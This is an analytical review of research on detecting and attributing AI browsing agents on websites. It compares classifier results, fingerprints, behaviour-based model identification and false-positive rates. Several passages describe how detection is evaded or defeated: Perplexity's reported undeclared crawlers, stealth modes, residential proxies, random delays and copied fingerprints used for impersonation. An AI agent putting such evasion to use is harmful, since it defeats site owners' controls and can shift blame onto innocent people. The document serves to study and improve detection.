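The path lengths alone do not show whether the pointer jumped or glided, but the number of recorded positions would. Kang and colleagues' script recorded the pointer at most once every 16 milliseconds, so a person who took half a second to reach the button would leave about 30 positions, while a jump would leave one. (Elsewhere the paper gives the interval as 1 millisecond, but a jump would still leave only one position.) Jumps are more likely, because Kang and colleagues also remark that the agents generally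 relied on the keyboard more than on pointer movement, and because Choudhary and colleagues found no pointer tracks before clicks either. But Kang and colleagues ran different software from Wang and colleagues, and some of it may have moved the pointer in steps.

If the pointer did jump, path length depends on the page as much as on the agent, because it grows with the number of clicks and the distance between the items clicked. Skyvern had the shortest paths in Kang and colleagues' test, possibly because it filled in the email field without clicking it first. The other agents' paths would also have been short on a page where the button was right beside the field.

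Another test page hid a button until the pointer was over a panel. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read the page's underlying structure, where an agent can find a button that isn't yet visible, while agents that rely on screenshots have no reason to look for it. A click like this may be a better clue than path length, because it depends on how the agent reads the page.

All these pointer tests assume the visitor uses a mouse or trackpad. On a phone, a person's finger also reaches the button without crossing the page, and people who navigate by keyboard may never move a pointer.

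## How accurately have experiments told AI agents apart?

In three experiments published in 2026, classifiers that combined several kinds of evidence identified AI browsing agents almost perfectly. But they had trained on the same agents, mostly running on the same machines and doing the same tasks. When one team tested its classifier on an unfamiliar task, the F1 score using behaviour alone fell from above 0.99 to as low as 0.63.

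### The three experiments

Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply to a forum thread, making about 1,000 visits each. The local agents ran on a MacBook Air, a Windows laptop and an Ubuntu desktop. The researchers also asked 56 students to do each task three times on their own computers.

Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to fill in a short form. One was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The researchers also included visits from the automation tools Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. Their classifier used 1,370 visits and no behavioural features.

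Kang and colleagues compared their six agents' runs on the seven-page test site with visits by 30 people and with 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers.

All three teams used classifiers built from decision trees, which sort visits using a series of questions, such as whether the screen is wider than 1,400 pixels. A dash in the table means the team did not report a separate score for that evidence.

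| | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6, some in several modes | 6 |
| Visits per agent | About 1,000 | 65 to about 380 | 30 |
| Human visits | 546, by 56 students | 40, by the researchers | 30, by 30 people |
| Computers people used | Their own | Two Linux machines | One researcher's laptop |
| Training and test data | 80% and 20% of visits | 80% and 20%, redrawn 10 times | 29 runs and 1 run per class, 30 times |
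| F1, network address | – | 0.540 | – |
| F1, TLS | – | 0.415 | 0.744 |
| F1, headers | – | – | 0.790 |
| F1, request timing | – | – | 0.852 |
| F1, browser attributes | 0.822 | 0.931 | – |
| F1, behaviour | 0.999 | – | 1.000 |
| F1, all evidence | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

Scores in the same row are not directly comparable. For TLS, Fayolle and colleagues used only the JA4 value, while Kang and colleagues used 36 features, including HTTP/2 settings. The three crawlers also raised Kang and colleagues' average. Each crawler scored 1.0 on TLS, while Gemini scored zero and ChatGPT and Claude scored below 0.5. Without the crawlers, the average for the six agents and the human class is about 0.64 for TLS instead of 0.744, and 0.70 for headers instead of 0.790.

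Similarly, in the other student experiment, Wang and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.797 from browser attributes with the seven agents alone, and 0.822 after they added people. They took the increase as a sign that agents and people differ. But the classifier had become no better at telling the agents apart. Adding an eighth class with a perfect score, and changing nothing else, gives (7 × 0.797 + 1) / 8, which is also 0.822.

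### Why did browser attributes score 0.82 in one study and 0.93 in the other?

Both classifiers made more mistakes on some agents than on others. In Wang and colleagues' data, every class with its own fingerprints got a perfect result. All the errors involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which produced identical fingerprints on the MacBook. If the other five classes each scored 1.0, these three averaged about 0.53.

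The classifier labelled the shared MacBook fingerprint "Atlas" because Atlas had produced it most often. Atlas ran only on the MacBook, while the researchers split Claude's visits between the MacBook and the Windows laptop and also ran Browser Use on Ubuntu. If they had run Claude 1,000 times on the MacBook and Atlas 500 times, the classifier would have labelled the same fingerprint "Claude". A better algorithm could not have told the three agents apart on the MacBook, because their readings there were the same.

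Shared machines can't be the whole explanation, because Fayolle and colleagues also ran several local agents on the same two computers. The larger difference is probably in what the two teams recorded. Wang and colleagues used a selection of FingerprintJS readings, such as fonts, screen size and processor cores, which mostly describe the computer. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded request headers, browser versions, permissions, window size and the automation flag, which can differ between two agents on one laptop. For example, Crawl4AI ran Chromium 145, while Claude for Chrome ran in Chrome 144.

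The larger share of cloud agents in Fayolle and colleagues' study probably helped too. Three of its six agents ran in the cloud, including Browser Use, which also ran locally, compared with two of seven in the other study. Cloud agents often have unusual settings that make them easy to recognise. Skyvern was easy to recognise both in the study that ran it locally and in the one that ran it in the cloud.

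The only confusion in the 0.93 result was between two cloud classes, Browser Use's ordinary and stealth modes, which are the same product on similar servers. A site that needed only the product's name could ignore this mistake, so for that purpose 0.93 understates the classifier's performance on this data set. Both figures mostly reflect how many near-identical classes the researchers asked the classifier to separate, so neither is a general measure of how well browser attributes identify agents.

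### The same machines in training and testing

A random split puts repeated visits from one computer in both the training and the test data, so the classifier can do well by recognising the computer rather than the agent. This matters most for browser attributes and network features.

In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the human visits came from 56 students, who made almost ten visits each. The researchers do not mention keeping each student's visits together when they split the data into training and test sets. If the split was random, nearly every student in the test data would also have appeared in the training data. The classifier could then have learned to recognise those students' computers as "human" without learning what distinguishes people's computers from agents' in general. The behavioural score doesn't depend on the computers in this way, but the classifier may still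 have been trained on the same students' typing.

Hardware could not separate people from local agents in Fayolle and colleagues' study, because both used the same two machines. However, the 40 human visits leave only about eight for each test, and half of those visits used Firefox, which no AI agent used. Some recorded attributes, including battery state, connection quality and available storage, can also change from day to day. If the researchers ran one agent's visits in a single batch, these values could have identified the batch, though the study did not demonstrate this.

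Kang and colleagues, whose human visits all came from one laptop, partly tested for this problem by removing features that might reveal where a visit came from, such as JA4 values, browser names and header order. The overall TLS score fell from 0.744 to 0.711, but the score for human visits fell from 0.966 to 0.836, the largest drop of any class. This is consistent with the laptop having made human visits easier to identify. Some information about the machine may also have remained, because the list of removed features doesn't include cipher order, which depends on the processor.

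The behavioural features still gave a perfect score after those removals, but it depended on the test site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the task on the last page in all 30 runs, and the features included whether visitors completed such tasks. This helped separate the four from AutoGen and Browser Use, but an ordinary shop has no equivalent page.

The sample was also small. If a classifier correctly identifies all 30 visits from one agent, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is still about 10%, because a classifier with that error rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. This limit also assumes that future visits come from the same set-up. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test later versions of the agents and that their classifier may become less accurate as agents change.

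Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. The controls fully blocked only Manus, while the classifier recognised all seven agents. Cloudflare blocked some page fetchers run by Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' browsing agents still finished their tasks. This is good evidence that the free controls let agents through. But the classifier had trained on about 800 visits from each agent, and Manus was probably blocked because it identifies itself, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either would handle an unfamiliar agent.

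### Which "Claude" and "ChatGPT" were these?

The three studies have fewer agents in common than it appears from their lists. Wang et al. and Fayolle et al. both tested the consumer products Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent. Kang et al. used "Claude" and "Gemini" to mean the models Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers ran through developer tools, probably in a browser of their own.

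The "ChatGPT" class is harder to identify. Kang and colleagues describe it as a computer-use model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but cite a help page for a ChatGPT product. Its traffic looks more like that of a browser the researchers ran themselves, because every request named HeadlessChrome and left out the usual language header, as Claude's and Gemini's did. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent adds signature headers to its requests, while Kang and colleagues list no unusual headers for their "ChatGPT" class. OpenAI could have changed its product between the studies, but ChatGPT Agent and the "ChatGPT" class are probably different software.

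The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier could separate six particular set-ups, not that a site could use it to recognise Anthropic's or OpenAI's consumer agents. A fairer test would be to train a classifier on one team's data and try it on another's. Wang et al. and Fayolle et al. have both released their data, and four products appear in both data sets, so someone could at least try this with the browser attributes that both teams recorded.

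### What happened on an unfamiliar task?

In one harder test, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, holding out each task in turn.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour | F1, behaviour and browser attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Forum reply | 0.800 | 0.932 |

Behavioural features did much worse because the tasks called for different actions. The flight form had many short fields, date pickers and menus, while the shopping task had one search box and the forum task had one long reply. Many behavioural features, such as the number of `input` events or the average scrolling distance, depend on the page as well as the agent. A classifier trained only on short searches and long replies therefore has little basis for identifying an agent from how it fills in a flight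 form.

With browser attributes added, every score stayed above 0.93. The researchers call this drop negligible and conclude that browser attributes make the classifier more robust. That is right for a new task, but the test used the same computers, so it doesn't show whether the same is true on different ones. Four of the agents had unique fingerprints, so they were easy to recognise on any task. Behaviour was needed mainly to tell Atlas, Browser Use and Claude apart.

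The forum task had the lowest combined score even though it had the highest score from behaviour alone. Claude's typing may explain this. Claude typed only in the forum task, where the instructions told it to. A classifier trained on the other two tasks would have had no examples of Claude typing, but it would have had examples of Browser Use typing on the same computers. If it confused the two agents, the combined score would suffer most, because browser attributes could not tell them apart. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

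On a new computer, unlike on a new task, behaviour might remain a fairly reliable clue, while fonts, screen size and core count could mislead the classifier. None of the three teams trained a classifier on an agent running on one set of machines and tested it on the same agent running on another, with either the same task or a new one. The scores above 0.93 are therefore the best available evidence for unfamiliar tasks, but they probably overstate how well the classifier would identify an agent run by an unfamiliar customer.

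### How quickly can a site reach a verdict?

A site has a visitor's TLS values and browser attributes as soon as the page's script has run, but it can't collect behavioural data until the visitor does something.

Wang and colleagues repeated their classification using only the first 5 seconds after the visitor's first recorded action, then the first 10, and so on up to 3 minutes. The score levelled off after about 3 minutes when they used behaviour alone, and after about 1 minute when they added browser attributes.

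The agents typically finished their tasks within 3 minutes, so a site that relied only on behaviour might not have its most accurate classification until the booking was complete. A classification that late could still help with traffic statistics or with reviewing an order before it ships, but it would be less useful for stopping a login or hiding an article.

Kang and colleagues measured progress through a visit in requests instead of seconds. After three requests, combining all the evidence gave an F1 score above 0.60. TLS and headers contributed most at this stage, and behaviour became more useful as the visit went on. Request timing scored only about 0.3 after the first few requests, compared with 0.852 over whole visits, because a few pauses are not enough to estimate an agent's usual pace. The researchers suggest putting a harmless page in front of protected material so that the site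 can gather evidence before deciding what to show.

Their recording script usually held its data until the visitor left or hid the page, to avoid adding requests to the traffic under study. A site would have to send behavioural data sooner to act during the visit.

### Newer studies separate agents from scripts

Two studies published since July 2026 tried to distinguish AI agents from people and from ordinary scripted bots. This is easier than identifying which agent made a visit, but both studies tested something the three larger comparisons did not.

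In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shop. Twelve people used their own devices, and the agents were Browser Use, OpenAI's Codex Computer Use and a language model controlling Playwright. Some of the scripted bots used Browser Use or the same Playwright tool without a language model, so recognising the tool was not enough to recognise an agent. Bots and agents that used the same tools also had the same JA4 values.

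The researchers trained four classifiers on data from two shopping tasks and eight people, then tested them on a third task and the remaining four people. They did this three times, leaving out a different task each time. The F1 scores ranged from 0.944 to 1.0. Every classifier correctly labelled all 24 human test visits, and the only errors were between bots and agents. The weakest classifier, a logistic regression, labelled 47 bot visits as agents, all of them among the 120 bot visits for the task of choosing a wireless mouse.

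This is better evidence than a random split would give, because the classifiers had not been trained on data from these people or their devices. But four people are a very small sample, and the test used the same three agents as the training. Timing features raised the scores by 6 to 8 percentage points, although Xu and Li warn that request timing is easy to change. A script that paused for 3 seconds between requests would look more like an agent.

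Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers to separate people from bots, with no AI agents in the training data, then tested them on the recorded Claude sessions. The only possible labels were "human" and "bot".

| Type of classifier | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer, a more complex neural network | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
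| XGBoost | 0.0% |

Once the classifiers were trained on examples of a third class, "agent", they identified every agent session in all 30 runs, which covered three types of classifier and ten random splits of the data.

Both results call for caution because the study had only one agent, its human sessions were CAPTCHA recordings, and the researchers generated the bot data from statistical distributions instead of recording real bots. Removing features tied to typing and scrolling did not reduce the agent score, which makes it less likely that the classifier had simply learned to recognise the tasks. This doesn't rule out differences in how the two sets of sessions were recorded.

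The first result is still a useful warning that a classifier's performance on people and ordinary bots may not show whether it will detect an unfamiliar agent such as Claude. The four classifiers had the same training data, yet XGBoost caught every agent and the others each missed at least 30%. Choudhary and colleagues attribute XGBoost's success to coincidental clues, such as missing scroll events, and expect it to be brittle.

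## Can a fingerprint name the model, the company or the person behind a visit?

A fingerprint can often identify the product behind a visit. Under good conditions, an agent's behaviour can also reveal its language model. Identifying the person or organisation that set the task requires other records, most of which belong to the companies that run the agents.

### From the engine to the product

Identifying each layer of software takes separate evidence. Engine tests can show that a browser uses Chromium's engine, but identifying the build takes finer differences, such as property counts or brand names. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, Microsoft Edge pointed to Skyvern only because no other tool ran in it and all the human visits used Chrome or Firefox.

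To identify the automation layer, a site needs evidence of how software controls the page, such as the very short clicks that Playwright produces. OpenClaw, Crawl4AI and Skyvern all use Playwright, so to tell them apart the site must look for behavior specific to each harness, such as Skyvern typing only the last 20 characters of a long text.

Agents can differ in these habits even when they run the same model. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and their classifier still told the three apart. They also warn that it would treat two agents with identical underlying systems and decision processes as one, which might happen if a company sold an open-source agent under its own name.

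Knowing the product can narrow down the model if the maker offers only a few. Fayolle and colleagues used Claude for Chrome with two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Sonnet passed a CAPTCHA that Opus failed, because Opus found the right spot but didn't manage to click it. A site might use such a difference to tell apart two models in one product. An open-source harness can run many more models, so a site would need a more general method.

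### Identifying the model from its actions

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify an agent's model from behaviour alone. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They ran nine on their own servers and used five through online services. All 14 controlled Chromium through the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives the model screenshots and turns its decisions into Playwright commands.

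Each model attempted 1,050 tasks from four sets. Two sets contained questions to answer from Wikipedia, and two contained descriptions of products to find on Amazon. A script passively recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes. The researchers condensed each visit into 41 features, such as the average pause between events and the share of clicks that landed on links. They left out headers and network addresses. The table gives F1 scores for XGBoost, their best type of classifier.

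| Task set | Website | Average of 14 models | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 0.794 | 0.637 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.961 (Seed-2.0-Lite) |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.753 | 0.527 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.974 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| WebShop | Amazon | 0.742 | 0.454 (GLM-4.6V-Flash) | 0.934 (Seed-2.0-Lite) |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.726 | 0.576 (Gemma-4-26B) | 0.877 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

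The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is the score for one model on one task set. The averages, 73% to 79%, are a better guide. The weakest result was 45.4%, still far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing among 14 models. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 66% to 75%.

The classifier identified UI-TARS-1.5-7B more easily than Claude Opus 4.6, although UI-TARS answered less than 3% of the FRAMES test questions correctly and Opus answered 88%. The classifier was therefore not simply sorting models by ability.

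Identification also required a fairly long visit. The average score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An agent that fills in one short form may leave before the site has enough evidence to identify it.

### Why timing carries most of the signal

The most useful features included how much the pauses between events varied, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. These pauses depend on the model because the harness sends it a screenshot and waits for a decision. Larger models and those that write out more reasoning usually take longer. All 14 models used the same harness, so most of the differences in pace came from the models and the computers running them.

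Lugoloobi and colleagues partly separated those two causes by running three models with two different serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on visits with one program and tested on visits with the other scored 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Without timing features it still scored 0.70 to 0.73, so the models also differed in what they did, such as where they clicked. But the researchers didn't vary the graphics chips or the location of the servers, so a provider might change a model's fingerprint just by moving the model to faster machines.

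Random delays between actions weakened a classifier that had not trained on them, but retraining largely restored its accuracy.

### A new harness, website or model

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Browser Use, which gives the model a page's HTML text as well as screenshots. They tested six models on one set of Wikipedia tasks and one set of Amazon tasks. Guessing would score about 0.17.

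| Harness in the training data | F1 on Midscene.js visits | F1 on Browser Use visits |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js only | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use only | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

A new harness can cause the classifier to misidentify a model. As a simplified example, suppose model A takes 2 seconds to decide and model B takes 5. In a harness that adds 1 second, the site records pauses of 3 and 6 seconds. In a harness that adds 4 seconds, A's pauses last 6 seconds, so a classifier trained on the first harness will mistake A for B.

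Pooling data from both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81, because the classifier then had examples of every model in each harness. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a model in a third harness, such as the internal one behind the false tip in Philadelphia.

Classifiers also did poorly on websites they weren't trained on. Those trained on Wikipedia visits scored 0.30 on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon visits scored 0.26 on Wikipedia, so a site would need recordings from its own pages. A large company could afford this. Collecting all the main data took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the online models, and retraining took about 3 seconds.

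The classifier had more trouble with models missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could flag its visits as unknown. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier rates a visit from the unknown model as less familiar than a visit from a known one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, including 0.38 on WebShop, although it was among the easiest models to identify when the classifier had trained on it. Without that training, its visits evidently looked like some other model's, so a site could attribute a newly released model's visits to an older model.

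All the visits in this study came from agents. A real site would first have to separate agents from people, and mistakes at that stage would carry over into the identification.

### From the software to the operator

The company that makes a model usually doesn't operate the agent that visits a site. A shopper and a thief can both run Claude Opus 4.6 in Browser Use, and their software may behave identically. When Wang and colleagues checked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about 89,000 users had starred Browser Use and about 21,000 had starred Skyvern. Stars measure interest rather than use, but either tool's fingerprint could plausibly match thousands of customers.

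Network addresses don't reliably identify who is behind a visit either. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent always connected through Cloudflare's network, which doesn't identify the customer. Skyvern reached the test sites through 34 networks and Browser Use's ordinary cloud mode through 35, both mainly by routing traffic through the home connections of people who had no part in the task.

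A dispute in August 2025 illustrates the difficulty, although it concerned page fetching. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and told all bots to stay away. Perplexity still answered questions about their contents. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared fetchers, it saw visits from a browser that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to attribute 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity.

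Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with other users of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, which would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's figure. It called the mistake "a basic traffic analysis failure", as quoted in Daring Fireball (2025).

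Both companies could be partly right. The test sites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages through undeclared visits, because hardly anyone else knew the addresses. They are much weaker evidence for the daily total, whose accuracy depends on whether the fingerprint also matched other companies' traffic. Corral and colleagues don't describe their signals in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it did.

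### When a person and an agent share a browser

A site may be able to link an agent on a user's own computer to a name, because the agent inherits the user's browser and sometimes the cookies. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, explains that a site can match an anonymous visitor's fingerprint to a known user of the same site. The name comes from the site's account records and belongs to the browser's usual user, who may have asked the agent to do something different from what it did.

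A person and an agent can also take turns. Suppose a shopper signs in, asks an agent to fill a basket and then pays herself. The browser's fingerprint stays the same, so only the change in behaviour reveals the handover. Averaging can hide even that change. If half the clicks last 2 milliseconds and half last 110, the average is 56, which is typical of neither the agent nor the shopper.

A site could classify short stretches of the visit separately, but each stretch would contain less evidence. In the experiments by Wang, Fayolle, Kang, Lugoloobi and their colleagues, each visit was either entirely human or entirely automated, so the results don't show how well a classifier would find the point where a person took over from an agent, or an agent from a person.

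Control can also be shared within a single action. When someone asks Comet's Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. A US appeals court described this process in August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, saying the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026).

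The court nevertheless held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court limited that holding to the meaning of "access" in a federal anti-hacking law and its California counterpart. The ruling doesn't help a site identify the user or determine which actions that person requested.

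### Copied fingerprints and false blame

An impostor can also produce a perfect match to a known browser. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (2024) describes earlier work on a tool that can reproduce the fingerprint a script would collect from someone else's browser. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) discusses the risk of replay attacks, in which an attacker submits a victim's fingerprint to impersonate them, for sites that use fingerprints to check logins.

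*Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) examines a criminal market that sold profiles of victims, which could include browser fingerprints, cookies and saved logins. Fingerprints taken directly from victims' devices were rare, but buyers seemed to want them. If a thief used such a profile, the site might blame the victim. The cookie and password would not independently confirm the match, because they came from the same theft as the fingerprint.

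Someone could copy an agent's fingerprint to cast blame on the company that runs it. This would be more convincing than a false User-Agent string because the screen size and hardware readings would also match. An agent with the same unusual values on every visit, such as ChatGPT Agent, would be the easiest to imitate. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a site could detect an imitation by checking for a valid signature, but Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't sign theirs. A guilty operator could also claim that someone else imitated its software.

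### Which records could identify the operator?

Several organisations may hold records that could connect a visit to an operator.

| Record | Who may hold it | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, orders and delivery addresses | The website | Whose account the visitor used and where the goods went |
| Instructions, screenshots and actions | The agent's provider | Which customer set the task and what they asked for |
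| Requests to the model | The model's provider | Which account used which model, and when |
| Browser rentals | The cloud browser company | Which customer was using the browser |
| Subscriptions and usage fees | The provider and the payment company | Who paid |
| Browsing history and chats with the agent | The user | What the person asked for and when they took over |

The agent provider's logs would often be the most useful. Perplexity's servers receive Comet's screenshots and send back instructions, so Perplexity could record both. Amazon objected, alleging that this sent private account information to Perplexity, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). If a shop recorded a disputed order at 14:03:22, a provider that kept such logs could look for a task on the shop's site at that moment. An order number in a screenshot would confirm the match. But the shop would first have to know which provider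 to ask, and would then need the provider's cooperation or a court order.

The site's log may hint at which company's agent visited. In Wang and colleagues' Cloudflare test, Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers sent requests in addition to those from the local agents. If such a request reached a page with a secret address during a visit, it would be good evidence of which company's agent was there. On a busy public page, the evidence would be weaker, because the company's server might be fetching the page for someone else.

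Payment records probably exist for many agents, since every agent that Wang and colleagues tested needed either a paid subscription or credits from a model provider. But the payer may not be the operator, because an employer can pay for hundreds of staff and a thief can use a stolen card.

An operator who runs an open-source harness with a model on their own computer leaves no logs or payment records with an agent or model provider. The remaining evidence is the website's records, the operator's computer and perhaps an internet provider's record of who was using the network address. If the operator connected through someone else's home internet, the provider's record would identify the wrong household.

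## How often would such identification be wrong on a live website?

A detector that makes almost no mistakes in a laboratory can still wrongly flag thousands of people as AI agents on a busy website, because human visitors usually far outnumber agents. The share of its flags that are wrong depends on the mix of visitors as well as on the detector.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits, 2% of them from agents and the rest from people. Its detector catches 99% of agent visits and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 19,800 of the 20,000 agent visits, but also 9,800 of the 980,000 visits from people, so about 33% of its flags are wrong.

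The share of flags that are correct is *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*), where *s* is the agents' share of visits, *t* is the share of agents that the detector catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. The table gives this share for four cases, each with 1,000,000 visits.

| Agents' share of visits | Agents caught | False positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
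| 2% | 99% | 1% | 19,800 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 1% | 4,950 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 2% | 99% | 0.1% | 19,800 | 980 | 95% |
| 2% | 70% | 0.1% | 14,000 | 980 | 93% |

The detector in the last row misses three agents in ten, but its flags are much more likely to be correct than those in the first row. A site can often make this trade by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a visit.

Tests with equal numbers of each kind of visitor make "agent" labels look more reliable than they would be on a site with few agents. Choudhary and colleagues built a classifier that used only two measures of mouse activity, and 99.4% of its "agent" labels were right. The test had about 154 visits each from people, bots and agents, so the classifier mislabelled only one of 308 non-agents. At the same error rate, about 86% of the labels would be right on the example site, where 2% of visitors are agents. This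 estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm, which may have been a bot. Another of their classifiers used one measure and labelled every visitor an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but only a third of its labels were right in the balanced test, and only 2% would be right on the example site.

Naming the agent's model adds another source of error. If the site in the first row passed its 29,600 flagged visits to a classifier like that of Lugoloobi and colleagues, and the classifier named the right model for three in four agents, about 14,850 of the names (50%) would be correct. The 9,800 flagged people would also get a model name, because the classifier has no "human" label.

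### How common are agents on real sites?

AI traffic made up 1.25% of requests to DataDome customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026, according to DataDome figures reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). People made 73.41% of requests and other bots made the rest. At a 1.25% share, about 56% of identifications by the detector in the first row would be correct if all other visitors were people.

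Agents that operate browsers probably make up a far smaller share of requests, because DataDome's AI category also covers crawlers that collect text for language models. The category contained 52.7 billion requests, which implies about 4.2 trillion total requests in the year, or 350 billion a month. Abu-Fadel's article gives a later DataDome count of 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026. That would be only about 0.02% of an average month's traffic in the earlier data. At that share, about 2% of the requests flagged by a detector with a 1% false positive rate would come from agentic browsers. This estimate is rough because it compares two periods, counts requests instead of visits and leaves out agents that DataDome didn't recognise.

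The mix of traffic also varies from page to page. AI requests to login pages on DataDome's customers' sites rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026. *Why we use CAPTCHAs* (Ullrich, 2026) describes pages where only one of about 300 requests passed Cloudflare's Turnstile test, and concludes that 99.7% came from bots. This assumes that no human failed the test or left before finishing it, and Ullrich did notice a false positive on the login page. But if the estimate is roughly right, nearly every flag on those pages would be correct. The same detector could therefore be reliable on one page and nearly useless on another.

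### What does a perfect score on 109 visits prove?

Wang and colleagues' combined classifier made no errors in its test, which included about 109 of their 546 human sessions. If the true false positive rate were *p*, the chance of no errors in 109 independent sessions would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁹. This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.7%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate. At that rate, the example site would wrongly flag about 26,500 people, and only 43% of its flags would be right.

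After *n* independent sessions without an error, the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 3/*n*. A team would need about 3,000 such sessions to support a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to support one below 0.01%.

The 109 sessions weren't independent, because 56 students produced all the human data. A random fifth of the sessions would include about 50 of those students. If the classifier recognised either all of a student's sessions or none, the test would contain about 50 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to about 6%. Even 6% may be too low, since most of those students probably also appeared in the training data. A better test would keep some people out of the training data and report how many of them the classifier flagged at least once.

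Repeating a test on the same recordings doesn't solve this problem. Choudhary and colleagues made ten predictions for each of 2,299 sessions and never missed an agent. They counted all 22,990 predictions separately when they calculated a 95% interval of 99.984% to 100% for the detection rate. Counting each session once lowers the bottom of the interval to about 99.84%, which allows ten times as many misses.

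Their classifiers mislabelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human test sessions as ordinary bots, depending on the type of classifier, but none as agents. The researchers had generated some of the bot data to resemble human behaviour, so these rates may not carry over to real bots. On a site that blocked both bots and agents, these errors would still be false positives.

### People whose browsers look automated

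Some visitors are wrongly flagged more often than others. A 1% false positive rate could mean that every visitor has a 1% chance of being flagged on each visit, or that 1% of visitors are flagged every time. Venugopalan and colleagues report some of the few measured rates for people with unusual browsers. The table compares their consistency rules with two commercial detectors, and a dash means they reported no figure.

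| Visitors | Flagged by the consistency rules | Flagged by DataDome | Flagged by BotD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.2% | – | – |
| Brave | Some | 41% | None |
| Tor Browser | All | All | None |
| Safari | None | – | – |
| Chrome with uBlock Origin or Adblock Plus | None | – | – |

DataDome started flagging Brave after roughly the first ten requests on each device, so the 41% depends on how many requests each device sent. A longer test would have given a higher figure, and a test with only five requests per device might have given zero. The researchers sent all the requests from a few of their own devices, and this traffic may not resemble how most people use Brave.

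The Brave result is hard to reconcile with DataDome's advertised false positive rate of 0.01%. Brave has about 1% of the market, so flagging 41% of all Brave visits would alone add about 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, 40 times the advertised figure. Either ordinary Brave visits rarely trigger the flag, or the advertised rate leaves out many of these errors.

*How bot detection misfires on non mainstream browsers and privacy tools*, by the fraud detection vendor Castle, explains how such errors arise. It compares Firefox with LibreWolf, a privacy-focused version of Firefox, on one computer in France. LibreWolf reported a different screen resolution, colour depth and number of processor cores, and a time zone in Iceland. It also returned errors when the test queried the graphics hardware. A detector built to recognise ordinary Firefox could treat each difference as a sign of disguise.

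Some ad blockers cause a different problem by blocking the detection script itself, which makes a person's browser look like a simple bot that doesn't run JavaScript. The table shows no false alarms for ad blockers, but the researchers ran their own script on an obscure test site, and the blockers evidently let it collect a fingerprint. A widely used commercial script is more likely to be on a blocker's list.

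Castle also warns that these errors can reinforce themselves. If a company labels flagged visitors as bots and trains its next detector on those labels, the new detector learns to associate privacy tools with bots more strongly. It may then seem to improve because it is evaluated against the same mistaken labels.

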